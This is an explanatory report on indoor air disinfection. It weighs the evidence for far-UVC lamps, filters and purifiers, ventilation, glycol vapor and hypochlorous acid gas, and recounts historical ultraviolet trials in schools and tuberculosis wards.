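The eACH was less stable. In theory, a lamp's eACH should not depend on the room's ventilation. But the reductions that Hiwar and colleagues measured for *S. aureus* with a single lamp work out to about 64 eACH at 3 air changes per hour, 77 at 6 and 18 at 9. Five lamps, which produced almost five times as much light, gave about 133, 225 and 102. Either the air was less evenly mixed than the formula assumes, or the measurements vary a lot from day to day. Either way, a single eACH figure from a chamber is only a rough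 guide.

Spreading the light evenly seems to help. NHS National Services Scotland suggests in its report on the Leeds work that the best arrangement could need as little as one 15-watt lamp per 8 cubic meters. A 75-cubic-meter room would then need nine or ten lamps.

### The mouse-cage room

The largest reduction in live airborne virus, 99.8% or 412-fold, was in a working cage-cleaning room at a Columbia animal facility. Staff there empty soiled bedding from mouse cages, which stirs up a norovirus that infects mice but not people. Buonanno and colleagues put four far-UVC fixtures in the ceiling and turned them on and off in alternate weeks. Over four months, they took 12 air samples with the lamps on and 8 with them off.

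The room already had 36 air changes per hour. The same calculation as in Leeds gives 36 × (412 − 1), or about 14,800 eACH. Buonanno and colleagues considered this unrealistic because the layout suggested that much of the incoming air left the room without mixing. They divided the ventilation rate by an assumed mixing factor of 10, which reduced the estimate to 1,480 eACH. A factor of 5 would have given 2,960. The confidence interval for the 1,480 estimate runs from 200 to 3,600.

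The assumed mixing factor does not fit well with their own ventilation test. They released carbon dioxide and timed how quickly it cleared at six points, including the air sampler's location. The average was 49 air changes per hour, with a standard deviation of 20. If the effective rate were 3.6, the gas should have taken far longer to clear. Other papers have quoted the result without mentioning the mixing factor. For example, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, cite 1,480 eACH at 0.82 microwatts to support their own installation in Danish nursing homes.

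With 0.82 microwatts in the formula, k would have to be about 500 (1,480 ÷ (3.6 × 0.82)) to produce 1,480 eACH. The same researchers measured a k of 2.36 for this virus on the bench, which predicts only 7 eACH. Even with the reduced ventilation rate, 7 eACH would lower the virus by about two-thirds, not by 99.8%.

Buonanno and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that the bench tests underestimate k. Air moves smoothly through the small chamber, while particles in a room tumble, which might expose more of the virus to the light. The bench droplets may also differ from particles of mouse bedding. The Leeds results partly support this explanation, because the light also worked better there than the bench figures predicted, with a different microbe and better-controlled conditions.

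But the gap in Leeds was about 20-fold, compared with about 200-fold in the mouse room, and there are several reasons to distrust the larger one:

- The researchers took at least four samples on each sampling day, so 20 samples means no more than five days. The amount of virus in the bedding could have differed between those days, although chance alone is unlikely to produce a 400-fold difference.
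- Light may have reached the sampler's filter during the 40 minutes it took to collect each sample, inactivating virus that it had already caught. At the room's average light level and the bench k, this would account for about a threefold reduction.
- On the bench, about 8.5% of the norovirus was resistant, with a k of 0.35. If the same fraction had been resistant in the room, the lamps could not have reduced live virus by more than about 93%, however quickly they inactivated the rest. Buonanno and colleagues assume that this resistance does not matter when the virus receives many small doses.

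Nobody appears to have repeated the mouse-room experiment. Hiwar and colleagues mention a test by others in a meeting room, where an hour of far-UVC lowered the total bacterial count by an average of 66%. This is a much smaller effect, though the two results are not directly comparable because the meeting-room test measured ordinary background bacteria. The mouse-room study is good evidence that far-UVC can work in an occupied room, but poor evidence that a typical installation provides anything like 1,480 eACH.

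### Differences between microbes and between rooms

Some microbes resist the light much better than others. Griffin (2024), in *The antibacterial efficacy of far UVC light*, combined laboratory work with published data on 30 species. Gram-positive bacteria, which have thicker cell walls, were generally harder to inactivate than Gram-negative ones, as were spores compared with growing cells. The resistance of spores matters for anthrax, which an attacker would release in that form, though anthrax barely spreads between people.

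Microbes are often less sensitive to ultraviolet in humid air, according to *Evaluation of the decontamination efficacy of a portable air cleaner*, a study of 275-nanometer light. The Leeds experiments took place at about 50% humidity and the Columbia bench tests mostly at 50% to 70%, so they provide little evidence about very dry or very damp buildings.

Humidity also affects how quickly a virus dies without any light. Zhang and colleagues report natural inactivation rates for the airborne COVID-19 virus of 0.005 to 0.6 per minute, or 0.3 to 36 per hour. Suppose a lamp adds 10 eACH to a room with 1 air change per hour. At the slowest natural rate, the lamp reduces the virus in the air to about 12% of what it would otherwise be. At the fastest, it reduces it to only about 79%, because most of the virus would die quickly anyway. Katherine Ratliff, a researcher at the US Environmental Protection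 Agency (EPA), advises buyers to ask whether a manufacturer's figures allow for natural decay, and whether the test was in a large space or in a tiny chamber, where the device treats the same air repeatedly.

### Counting live virus

All these results depend on catching live virus and keeping it alive until someone can count it. Pan, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Infectivity of Influenza Virus and SARS-CoV-2 during Aerosol Sampling*, tested how much live virus is lost along the way. They sprayed influenza and COVID-19 viruses in human saliva into a 3.7-liter chamber and let the particles settle for 10 minutes. Some landed directly on living cells. Others landed in a thin layer of liquid, which the researchers immediately transferred to cells. They detected 100 times as much live virus when the particles landed directly on cells as when they landed in liquid first.

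If a sampler loses 99% of the virus whether the lamps are on or off, the percentage reduction stays the same. But if ultraviolet light weakens some viruses without fully inactivating them, those viruses might die in the sampler but still be able to infect someone who inhaled them, and the experiment would exaggerate the lamp's benefit. The experiment could also understate the benefit if the sampler mostly destroys the same fragile viruses that the light would have inactivated. Pan and colleagues did not test ultraviolet light, so the size and direction of any error in the far-UVC studies remain unknown.

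Heavy losses also make large reductions hard to measure. In one of the Leeds tests, five lamps left no detectable bacteria, which shows only that the concentration had fallen below the equipment's detection limit.

### Far-UVC or upper-room light?

Far-UVC and the 254-nanometer light of upper-room systems seem about equally effective against airborne viruses at the same dose. Welch and colleagues found in 2018 that inactivating 95% of airborne H1N1 influenza took 1.6 millijoules per square centimeter at 222 nanometers. A similar experiment by another group found that it took 1.1 at 254 nanometers.

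Upper-room light can be much stronger, because nobody is supposed to be in it. *The ventilation of buildings and other mitigating measures for COVID-19* (2020) describes a model by Beggs and Avital in which the upper zone has an average of 50 microwatts per square centimeter and particles spend 16% of their time there. A particle's average exposure in the room is therefore 50 × 0.16, or 8 microwatts per square centimeter, ten times what the international limit allows for far-UVC at 222 nanometers. The model gives about 109 eACH with a k of 3.77, and 11 with a k one-tenth as large. Buonanno and colleagues also cite an experiment by McDevitt and others that measured up to 1,000 eACH from an upper-room system, so very high figures are not unique to far-UVC.

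Upper-room light depends on good vertical air mixing and cannot treat breath passing directly from one person to another. Far-UVC could in principle treat that breath, and Esvelt thought doing so was necessary to contain a virus as contagious as measles.

Breath gets very little light as it travels between two people. If it takes 5 seconds in a room with 2.5 microwatts of far-UVC, the full-power average in Leeds, the dose is only 0.0125 millijoules. Using the bench k values, 99% of the COVID-19 virus would survive, and 86% of OC43 even at the higher figure of 12.4. A k of 20, roughly what the Leeds experiment implies for *S. aureus*, would leave 78%. Only a k close to the mouse-room value of 500 would inactivate nearly all the virus on the way, leaving 0.2%. The light is brighter directly under a lamp, which would help somewhat. But whether far-UVC can do much at close range depends heavily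 on how much the bench tests underestimate k.

Few experiments have directly tested protection at close range. Hiwar and colleagues released bacteria 2 meters from a sampler, with a lamp midway between them. The reduction there was 57.4%, compared with 88.5% when they sampled farther away, near the air outlet. Some of the bacteria reaching the closer sampler had probably circulated around the room first, so the protection along the direct path may have been lower than 57.4%. The bacteria also came out of a tube, without the force of a cough or speech.

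*Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology versus far UV-C light* compares the two approaches in a 49-cubic-meter room with medical equipment and 6 air changes per hour. The researchers sprayed MS2, a virus that infects bacteria, in the middle of the room and sampled the air 2 meters away. The far-UVC devices greatly reduced airborne MS2 within 2 minutes, compared with tests with no device running. That is fast for a room, but breath travels between people in conversation in much less time.

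The summary of *Are far UVC interventions overhyped*, an analysis by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, recommends a "wavelength-agnostic" approach because the safety, cost and real-world effectiveness of the different systems are still uncertain. That seems right for rooms with high ceilings and well-mixed air, where upper-room light may clean the shared air at least as well as far-UVC. The case for far-UVC is stronger in rooms with low ceilings, or wherever close contact causes most infections, if it proves to work quickly enough.

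### Testing the breath of infected people

Laboratory aerosols are rather unlike human breath. The Leeds bacteria came from a culture diluted in distilled water, and the Columbia viruses from a dilute salt solution with a little growth medium. Respiratory particles contain salts, mucus and proteins, and vary more in size. Because proteins strongly absorb 222-nanometer light, dried mucus might shield a virus inside a particle, especially a large one. If so, far-UVC would work less well on human breath than on laboratory aerosols.

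There is little evidence on this. Eadie and colleagues added 1% animal serum, which contains protein, and found no significant effect. Kitagawa and colleagues measured a k of 0.89 for the COVID-19 virus in a thin film of solution diluted tenfold, and 1.13 in one diluted a hundredfold. The difference is consistent with some shielding by the ingredients of the original solution, but it is small, and the virus was in a film rather than in airborne particles.

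Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, is paying for a more direct test. In March 2025 it published *Blueprint for Far-UVC*, a report on how the technology works and what evidence it still needs. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), an article introducing the report, argues that no company can afford to produce the standard of evidence that cautious institutions expect, and that academic groups have been working without coordination. *Blueprint for Far-UVC* makes ten recommendations on research, policy, engineering and communication, according to Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025).

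Blueprint's EXHALE program exposes aerosols from people to far-UVC light. Its funding is about $1 million for two teams, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) announcement *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient*. Santarpia's team in Nebraska is studying influenza and COVID-19, and a team from Emory University and Virginia Tech is studying influenza. Their measurements could show whether the bench values of k apply to particles that people exhale, but not how many infections the lamps prevent. UNMC expected the first results in mid-2026, but neither team appears to have published any by early December.

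## Measurements of filters, ventilation and disinfecting vapors

Filters catch an anthrax spore as readily as a soot particle of the same size, so assessing them does not involve the uncertainty over k that makes germicidal light hard to assess. Engineers can test them with smoke or salt instead of anything dangerous. In practice, the main limit is how much air goes through the filter.

### How fibers catch particles

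A filter is a mat of fine fibers, and the gaps between them are wider than most of the particles it catches. Air bends around each fiber, but a large particle has too much momentum to follow it and hits the fiber (impaction). A smaller particle follows the air but may pass so close that its edge touches the fiber (interception). Air molecules knock the smallest particles about, and this random motion carries many of them into a fiber (diffusion). Particles that touch a fiber generally stick to it.

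Impaction and interception weaken as particles get smaller, and diffusion weakens as they get larger, so the hardest particles to catch are in between, at about 0.3 micrometers. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) explains that HEPA's 99.97% rating applies at this size, and that the filters catch a larger share of both larger and smaller particles. A bare virus measures 0.05 to 0.1 micrometers, so it is easier to catch than a 0.3-micrometer particle. Most viruses also travel inside larger particles of mucus.

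A MERV-13 filter catches between half and three-quarters of particles from 0.3 to 1 micrometer, and more than 90% of those above 1 micrometer. A HEPA filter catches a larger share, but a MERV-13 device can still deliver more clean air, because the amount delivered is the airflow multiplied by the share of particles caught. Suppose a fan pushes 1,000 cubic meters of air an hour through a MERV-13 filter that catches 70% of the particles, but only 500 through a denser HEPA filter that catches nearly all of them. The MERV-13 device then delivers 700 cubic meters of clean air an hour and the HEPA device about 500.

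Near-perfect efficiency matters when air passes through the filter only once, as when a hospital blows air from an isolation room into a corridor. In an ordinary room, the same air passes through the filter repeatedly. Lerner and colleagues cite a laboratory test in which a HEPA device removed 85% of the airborne COVID-19 virus after one air change and 99.97% after seven, which took about 36 minutes. If a tenth of the air leaks around a HEPA filter, the filter performs no better than one without leaks that catches 90% of particles. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) advises building managers to check that filters fit their frames.

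### Purifiers on hospital wards

*The Removal of Airborne Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)* (Conway Morris, Sharrocks and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test with patients, which took place at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge in early 2021. The researchers put a large purifier in a four-bed COVID-19 bay and another in an intensive care bay. They left the machines off for a week, ran them day and night for a week, and then turned them off again. Each weekday they sampled the air for six hours and tested it for the virus's RNA.

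In the four-bed bay, they found RNA on all five days of the first week, on none of the five days with the purifier running, and on three of five days in the final week. The RNA was in particles larger than 1 micrometer, which even a MERV-13 filter mostly catches. Bacteria, fungi and other viruses also nearly disappeared while the purifier was on.

The absence of RNA probably makes the purifier look more effective than it was. The purifier moved about 1,000 cubic meters an hour in a bay of 107 cubic meters, which adds about 9 eACH to the existing 2 to 4 air changes. By the steady-state formula, that should leave 18% to 30% of the virus in the air. But the samples contained so little RNA to begin with that a fall of this size could easily have pushed it below the detection limit. The patients also changed from week to week, and some may have shed more virus than others.

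In intensive care, Conway Morris and colleagues found hardly any COVID-19 virus even with the purifier off, and their main test detected it once with the purifier on. They suggest that patients there were at a later stage of the disease and shed less virus. Other microbes did decline, so the purifier was working, but the result is weak evidence about its effect on the virus.

The machines also contained ultraviolet lamps. Since RNA can remain detectable after light has inactivated a virus, the filters probably account for most of the effect.

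Smoke tests give clearer results. *Interventions used to reduce infectious aerosol concentrations in hospitals* describes an Australian experiment in a 37-cubic-meter single room that already had 13.9 air changes per hour. Two household-sized purifiers raised the total to 39.2, and test smoke cleared about three times faster, in under 10 minutes, which is almost exactly what the purifiers' rated output predicts. Results elsewhere vary far more. *Hospital-borne hazardous air pollutants and air cleaning strategies* reports reductions of 12% to 99% for various filters and other devices, against microbes and other pollutants.

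These experiments measured what purifiers remove from the air, not how many infections they prevent. Conway Morris and colleagues called the effect on hospital infections uncertain and proposed measuring it next.

### Homemade boxes and the problem of noise

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people built their own purifiers by taping furnace filters to a box fan. The best-known design, the Corsi–Rosenthal box, has four or five filters for sides and a fan on top. Lerner and colleagues collected laboratory measurements of several designs. The last column converts them to eACH in the 75-cubic-meter example room.

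| Device | CADR (m³ per hour) | Added eACH |
|---|---|---|
| Fan with one filter | 255–425 | 3–6 |
| Typical commercial HEPA purifier | 510 | 7 |
| Fan with two filters | 680 | 9 |
| Fan with four filters | 765 | 10 |
| Five-panel Corsi–Rosenthal box | 1,020–1,440 | 14–19 |

The boxes perform well because several large filters side by side offer little resistance to the fan. But they are bulky and rather ugly, and someone has to build them properly.

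Both kinds of machine are loud at full speed. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on indoor air at the nonprofit 1Day Sooner, calls fan noise one of the biggest problems with filters, because people get annoyed and turn them off. Lerner and colleagues add that users run purifiers on low settings or move them to places where they work less well. Neither source gives a figure for how often this happens. This gap matters because a purifier that runs half the time provides half the clean air, and none of the laboratory ratings account for this.

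The loss of clean air from turning a machine down is easier to measure. One reviewer turned a popular purifier down from 56 decibels to 45 and found that it delivered 40% less clean air. An owner who tested a different model at home found that its output fell by half between the high and medium settings. Two machines on low can be better than one on high. Two of the reviewer's purifiers running at 45 decibels and 60% output each would produce about 48 decibels together and deliver 20% more clean air than one at 56 decibels. Builders have also begun to replace the box fan with several computer fans, which Lerner and colleagues say can move as much air more quietly.

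Shoppers can also buy the wrong device, because stores sell ionizers as "air purifiers" alongside HEPA machines, and some ionizers produce ozone. The National Air Filtration Association, a trade body whose members sell filters, says that nobody has proven that ionizers, ozone generators or plasma devices reduce infection in real buildings. The same objection applies to much of the evidence for filters, but there is no doubt that filters remove particles from the air.

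### Ventilation and its energy cost

Outdoor air dilutes everything in a room's air, including the carbon dioxide and chemical fumes that a particle filter leaves behind. Lerner and colleagues cite measurements in eight hospitals where opening windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes per hour, more than twice the 12 expected of mechanical ventilation in high-risk hospital rooms. Older buildings with big windows had the highest rates. A school bus reached 22 air changes per hour with its windows and roof hatches open and the defroster running.

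These rates depend on the weather and on whether occupants keep the windows open. People close windows because of cold, noise, smoke or insects, and many newer office buildings have no windows that open.

In cold weather, each air change per hour in the 75-cubic-meter room takes about 0.5 kilowatts of heat to warm the incoming air by 20 degrees Celsius. Four extra air changes per hour take about 2 kilowatts, the output of a large electric heater, while the room is in use. Heat recovery can return much of this heat, but most windows don't have it. A box fan uses about 80 watts and, with enough filters, removes more particles than the extra ventilation.

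Some evidence suggests that ventilation affects infection rates as well as air quality. *Building-associated risk of febrile acute respiratory diseases in army trainees* (1988) compared old and modern barracks at four American training centers over 47 months and found significantly more respiratory disease with fever in the modern, energy-efficient ones. Tighter buildings are a plausible cause, but old and new barracks can also differ in layout and crowding. Lerner and colleagues cite a larger effect at a university with a tuberculosis outbreak, where raising ventilation to 14 or 15 air changes per hour coincided with 97% fewer infections among close contacts. Outbreaks also end for other reasons, such as treatment of infectious people, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ventilation. There is less direct evidence for COVID-19. A systematic review of natural ventilation found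 20 studies, all favorable, but 16 were modeling studies and only one observed people.

### Filters in the ducts

A central system that recirculates air through a good filter avoids most of the heating cost. It is also out of sight, and nobody in the room can unplug it. But many existing fans have difficulty pushing enough air through even a MERV-13 filter, let alone a HEPA filter. If the airflow falls far enough, a better filter can deliver a smaller volume of clean air than the one it replaced.

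Better filters bring modest gains even when the fan is strong enough for them. Lerner and colleagues cite a simulated office in which a MERV-15 filter was equivalent to only 1.37 additional outdoor air changes per hour. In simulated schools, upgrading to MERV-13 cut the risk of measles by 28%, and upgrading to HEPA cut it by 33%. The difference is small because little air reaches the filter.

Ducts are common in the United States, Canada and Australia but rare in most of Europe and Asia, where radiators or wall-mounted units heat and cool each room. Worldwide, people spend perhaps a tenth of their indoor time in buildings with ducts, though this is a guess. Where ducts exist, filters remove far fewer particles than they could because the fan runs only part of the time. A system that recirculates a room's air four times an hour through a filter that catches 75% of the particles would provide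 3 eACH while running, but an average of only 0.6 to 0.8 at the mild-weather running times that Zhang and colleagues report. Leaving the fan on would therefore help more than any change of filter.

### How glycol vapor works

Propylene glycol is an ingredient in many foods and cosmetics, and triethylene glycol is common in stage fog and air fresheners. In small amounts, their vapors are invisible and nearly odorless. They also kill airborne microbes, as the physician O. H. Robertson and his colleagues reported in the early 1940s.

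Time magazine described how Robertson worked out that the vapor was responsible. If each droplet of glycol had to collide with a droplet containing bacteria, clearing the air should have taken between 2 and 200 hours, but it took seconds. Robertson concluded that the glycol droplets were giving off gas molecules, which are far more numerous than the droplets and dissolved in the water around the bacteria.

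How the glycol then inactivates microbes is less certain. Siddiqui and Pannu (2026), in *Glycol vapor pathogen disinfection*, describe glycol building up in the droplet until it makes the microbe's outer membrane leak, and possibly distorting the proteins a virus uses to enter cells. In *Antiviral Effect of Propylene Glycol against Envelope Viruses*, Hirama, Onishi and colleagues (2023), all employees of the Japanese company Kao, found that propylene glycol had strong effects on influenza only when it made up more than 55% of the liquid. If the same threshold applies in the air, the vapor has to keep dissolving until the droplet is mostly glycol.

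That would explain why glycols can work less well in damp air, where droplets hold more water and dilute the glycol. In an early experiment, glycols inactivated airborne bacteria at 25% relative humidity but not at 80%. But in a recent study by Sultan and others in a simulated office, triethylene glycol worked best at 55%.

### The wartime trials

Triethylene glycol soon replaced propylene glycol because it worked at 5 to 10 milligrams per cubic meter, while propylene glycol needed 250 to 500. Doctors tried the vapors in children's wards and military barracks. *Air Purification by Glycol Vapor* (1948) described triethylene glycol as nontoxic, inexpensive and already in use.

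Reviewers still disagree about how successful the trials were. Siddiqui and Pannu cite pediatric wards where airborne bacteria and respiratory infections both fell. Lerner and colleagues, who also cover the barracks trials, conclude that some studies greatly reduced airborne microbes but that the effect on infections was less clear. Their conclusion seems safer. Soldiers who sleep in a treated dormitory still eat and train together, so even very clean air at night might prevent few infections.

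The equipment of the time also could not reliably keep the vapor at the right concentration, and salesmen promised too much. Antibiotics then made the effort seem less urgent. EPA's *Efficacy Data and Labeling Requirements* (1980) still accepted that glycol vapors significantly reduce live airborne bacteria if a device dispenses them properly and continuously.

### Recent glycol experiments

*Propylene glycol inactivates respiratory viruses and prevents airborne transmission* (Styles, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) revived interest in propylene glycol. The chemical inactivated influenza, the COVID-19 virus and, less easily, rotavirus, which has no outer membrane. Mice that breathed airborne influenza together with the vapor survived. Mice in a chamber are very different from people in an office, but few other air-cleaning experiments have exposed living animals.

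*Inactivation of airborne pathogen surrogates by triethylene glycol* (Desai, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of triethylene glycol. The researchers filled a sealed 16-cubic-meter chamber with the vapor at about 0.7 milligrams per cubic meter, then sprayed in harmless stand-ins for dangerous microbes. In the first samples, after about 15 minutes of contact, 98% of two viruses that infect bacteria were inactive, as were 58% to 95% of the bacteria. In samples that began at 35 minutes, at least 99% of every microbe was inactive except for a mold, even though the mold had received almost three times as much glycol.

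Desai and colleagues calculate that a 99% reduction in 15 minutes is equivalent to 18.4 air changes per hour. That would compare well with a purifier, but they tested all but one of the organisms only once, and the microbes were not in mucus or saliva, which might protect them. Two of the researchers also work for companies behind the product, Grignard Pure.

EPA tested Grignard Pure independently during the pandemic, in its own chamber, after allowing the product's emergency use in six states. It placed test surfaces on the floor to check whether the virus was dying or just settling. At 1.2 to 1.5 milligrams per cubic meter, the product reduced one of the same viruses by 99% to 99.9% within 30 to 90 minutes. If the smaller reduction goes with the shorter time, this is about 5 to 9 eACH, less than Desai and colleagues found with half as much glycol. The agency tried adding the glycol before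 the virus and after it, and the glycol worked faster when it was already in the air.

Ventilation and filters in real buildings also remove the vapor. Sultan and others measured 8.6 to 16.5 eACH from the vapor in their simulated office, and the benefit was smaller when they increased ventilation or fitted better filters. Unlike a lamp, a vapor can therefore lose some of its effect when combined with other methods in the room.

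At these concentrations, glycol vapor also does little against transmission at close range. At the rate Desai and colleagues measured for the two viruses, it would inactivate only about 2% of the virus in the 5 seconds that breath takes to pass between two people. Robertson got much faster results with propylene glycol, but they required hundreds of times as much vapor.

### Is it safe to breathe all day?

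The American occupational guideline for triethylene glycol is 10 milligrams per cubic meter over a working day, about 15 times the level in Desai and colleagues' main tests. Early researchers kept rats and monkeys in air saturated with the vapor for 12 to 18 months and found no damage. Infants spent weeks or months in treated wards without apparent injury. EPA (2006) considered a qualitative risk assessment sufficient.

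Siddiqui and Pannu cite studies of stage fog that give some reason for caution. Among theater workers, average exposures of only 0.49 milligrams per cubic meter were associated with irritated noses and throats. People who worked closest to the fog machines had poorer lung function, and those with more exposure over the previous two years reported more wheezing and chest tightness.

Siddiqui and Pannu argue that air disinfection would use much less glycol than stage fog, but their own figures don't clearly support this. The EPA test used more than twice the average exposure in the theater studies. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the theater figure counts airborne droplets while the disinfection figures include vapor. In Desai and colleagues' main tests, only about 6% of the glycol was in droplets. Disinfection could therefore be much less irritating than stage fog if the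 droplets cause the irritation, but it might not be if the vapor contributes too.

Heating glycol can also produce formaldehyde, and old fluid can release other irritants. Nobody has followed a large group of people, including those with asthma, through years of continuous exposure. An office worker would breathe the vapor for about 2,000 hours a year, so a mild irritant effect could matter much more for them than for someone at a concert.

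### Hypochlorous acid gas

Hypochlorous acid, the active ingredient in chlorinated water, can also disinfect air as a gas. Narihata, Minamiguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid inactivation of aerosolised influenza virus using low-concentration gaseous hypochlorous acid*, exposed airborne H1N1 influenza to 10 to 20 parts per billion of the gas for several seconds. This inactivated 99.2% to 99.8% of the virus in wet droplets. Adding mucin, the main protein in mucus, made little difference.

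Once the droplets had dried, the gas had no significant effect. It worked about three times better at 50% humidity than at 30%, which fits the idea that it has to dissolve in water first. Indoors, small droplets of breath often dry in less than the several seconds the experiment allowed. The gas might therefore inactivate some virus near an infected person's mouth, where filters are of little use, but have almost no effect on the dry particles that build up in the rest of the room.

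## Early ultraviolet trials in schools and on tuberculosis wards

In the 1930s, researchers began testing whether disinfecting the air with conventional 254-nanometer ultraviolet lamps would reduce infections, largely because of William Wells, a sanitary engineer at Harvard. In *Airborne Infection and its Control*, Nardell traces the idea to New England's textile mills, where Wells found that water sprayed to keep down dust was putting bacteria into the air. Wells reasoned that coughs and sneezes might do the same, with the droplets drying into particles light enough to stay airborne.

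In 1935 Wells showed that ultraviolet light could kill bacteria floating in air, and hospitals soon tried it. Reed (2010) describes some of the early results in *The History of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation for Air Disinfection*. A surgeon at Duke University reported that wound infections in clean operations fell from 11.62% to 0.24% with strong ultraviolet light shining over the operating table. At a Boston children's hospital, the infection rate was 2.7% among infants whose cubicles were separated by barriers of ultraviolet light, compared with 12.5% on a control ward. In another study, upper-room lamps nearly halved infections on infant wards with little natural ventilation but made no difference where doors and windows stood open, a pattern the steady-state formula would predict.

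### Measles in the Philadelphia suburbs

Between 1937 and 1941, Wells and his wife Mildred, a physician, tested upper-room lamps in day schools in suburban Philadelphia. Among children without immunity to measles, 53.6% caught it in the schools without lamps, compared with 13.3% in the schools with lamps. These figures exclude children who caught it from a brother or sister.

The schools with ultraviolet lamps had a larger share of susceptible children, which should have made their outbreak worse. They also taught the younger pupils, who normally catch measles more often. According to The New Republic's *In 1941 We Thought We Could Eradicate Airborne Diseases*, the researchers were surprised that the epidemic stopped among the young children while it was rampant in the older classes.

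But there were only a few schools, and they were not randomly assigned. One child can make a big difference to a measles outbreak. *Airborne spread of measles in a suburban elementary school* describes a later outbreak in New York State in which the first case was roughly ten times as infectious as the cases that followed. If a child like that attended a school without lamps, the lamps would look more effective than they were. Wells checked measles rates in other nearby schools without lamps, and Reed reports that they supported the result, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

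The lamps could also have prevented three-quarters of the cases by blocking less than three-quarters of transmission, because a child who avoids measles can't pass it on. In the simplest epidemic model, if each case infected about 25% fewer others, an outbreak that would have reached 53.6% of susceptible children would reach 13.3%.

### Trials that found little or nothing

Other researchers tried lamps in schools, dormitories and barracks during the 1940s and 1950s, mostly with disappointing results.

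| Setting | Where the lamps were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rural schools, upstate New York | Whole school buildings | Did not reproduce Wells's success against measles |
| London schools | Classrooms | Did not reproduce Wells's success against measles |
| New Haven schools | Some classrooms in 8 of 36 buildings | No visible effect on absences over 4.5 months |
| Pleasantville, New York | Schools and many other gathering places | No effect on respiratory illness over three school years |
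| Naval training centers | Barracks | About 20% fewer sick-bay admissions for respiratory illness |
| Boys' institution, Washington, DC | Two of four dormitories | No consistent effect over six years |

In the most ambitious trial, the organizers put lamps in all the schools in the village of Pleasantville, several churches, the children's room of the library, the cinema, the scout huts and the most popular soda fountain. Downes's *The Control of Acute Respiratory Illness by Ultra-Violet Lights* compared the village with a control, nearby Mt. Kisco. Visitors called on about 530 families in Pleasantville and 570 in Mt. Kisco every 28 days during the school year and asked about colds, sore throats, coughs and influenza.

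School-age children in Pleasantville had 9% to 19% more reported illness than those in Mt. Kisco, depending on the year. Downes attributes the difference to reporting, since professional families in both villages reported more illness than laborers' families, and Pleasantville had more professionals. Within each occupational group, the two villages had similar rates, and illness rose and fell in much the same weeks. An effect as large as the one in Philadelphia would have been obvious, but a 10% reduction might have been missed because the villages differed so much in other ways.

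The naval trials were the most encouraging. The researchers thought a 20% reduction justified more field research but not wider use of the lamps. In the Washington dormitories, which held only about 45 to 70 boys each, illness was sometimes more common under the lamps and sometimes less.

A more favorable result comes from *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students* (Ryan, 2023), which analyzed attendance at an American preschool that installed ultraviolet lamps in every classroom in December 1945. In Ryan's model, the lamps cut absences for respiratory illness by a third to a half, except in high summer. The reduction lasted through an influenza epidemic in 1946–47.

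Ryan suggests that treating whole buildings may work better than treating some classrooms, because children mix throughout a school. But his preschool had no control group, and the attendance figures come from a document probably written by Westinghouse, which made the lamps. The company would have had much less reason to publicize a school where absences stayed the same, so this one may have been chosen because its results were good.

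### Did the children catch measles on the bus?

The usual explanation for the failures is that children caught measles outside the treated rooms. Nardell blames school buses in rural New York and crowded tenements in London. Children in the wealthy Philadelphia suburb, by contrast, supposedly had few chances to catch it outside school.

The explanation is plausible, but much of it came from people who already believed the lamps worked. Reed's sources for the role of buses and other contacts are books by Wells and by Richard Riley, Wells's former student and collaborator. An obvious check would be to compare children who took the bus with children who walked, but neither Reed nor Nardell mentions such a comparison.

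There is some better evidence for it. Mildred Wells, who ran a parallel study of measles and chickenpox in Pleasantville, originally decided not to study colds there, partly because of "the multiplicity of exposure in and out of the school". She had this objection in mind when she designed the study, before anyone knew the lamps would fail to reduce colds.

Lamps have also tended to work better where people stay in one place. During the 1957 influenza pandemic, 1.9% of patients in a veterans' hospital ward with upper-room lamps caught influenza, compared with 18.9% in a ward without them. These were long-stay tuberculosis patients, who did not ride buses or go home at night as schoolchildren do. However, this compares only two wards, and the virus might have entered one more often than the other.

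The Pleasantville result is harder to explain away, because the lamps there also covered places where children gathered after school. Pleasantville was also a fairly wealthy suburb, with 54% of household heads in professional or managerial jobs. Perhaps the colds spread between children sitting close together beneath the lamps, or at home, where there were no lamps. Pupils spent only three to six hours of each school day in treated rooms. These explanations are reasonable, but if infection in any untreated place can account for a failed trial, no failed trial can be evidence against the lamps.

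The speed of the epidemic might matter as much as the buses. In the simple model that fits the Philadelphia figures, a 25% cut in transmission has a large effect because each case there would have infected only about 1.4 others even without lamps. If each case would have infected three others, the same cut would only lower the share of susceptible children infected from 94% to 85%. The apparent benefit of the same lamps could therefore vary greatly between towns. Ryan mentions that some school epidemics may have been "blunted", with fewer cases at a time over a longer period, which is roughly what a modest cut in transmission would do.

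Even if outside infection does explain the failures, it would also limit what lamps in schools could do in a real epidemic.

### Guinea pigs as air samplers

Tuberculosis researchers found a way to test the lamps without counting infections caught elsewhere, such as on buses. Ordinary air samplers don't work for this disease, because a ward's air contains very few live tuberculosis bacteria and faster-growing microbes take over the cultures. But guinea pigs catch tuberculosis very easily, so researchers can pipe a ward's exhaust air to a room full of them and use skin tests to see how many become infected.

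Riley and Wells built the first such ward at a veterans' hospital in Baltimore in the 1950s. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a sealed ventilation system that carried air from six patient rooms to a chamber of 150 guinea pigs. Garrison, Morton and Norman report in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* that about three animals a month became infected, as Wells had predicted. Skeptics suggested that the animals were catching the disease some other way. The researchers then added a second group, whose air first passed ultraviolet lamps in the duct. Over two years, none of these animals became infected, while those breathing untreated air kept catching tuberculosis at the same rate as before.

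The protection was complete, but all the air had to pass through strong light in a narrow duct. Riley also meant to test upper-room lamps, but according to *Institutional Tuberculosis Transmission* (Mphaphlele, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2015), the hospital took the ward back before he could.

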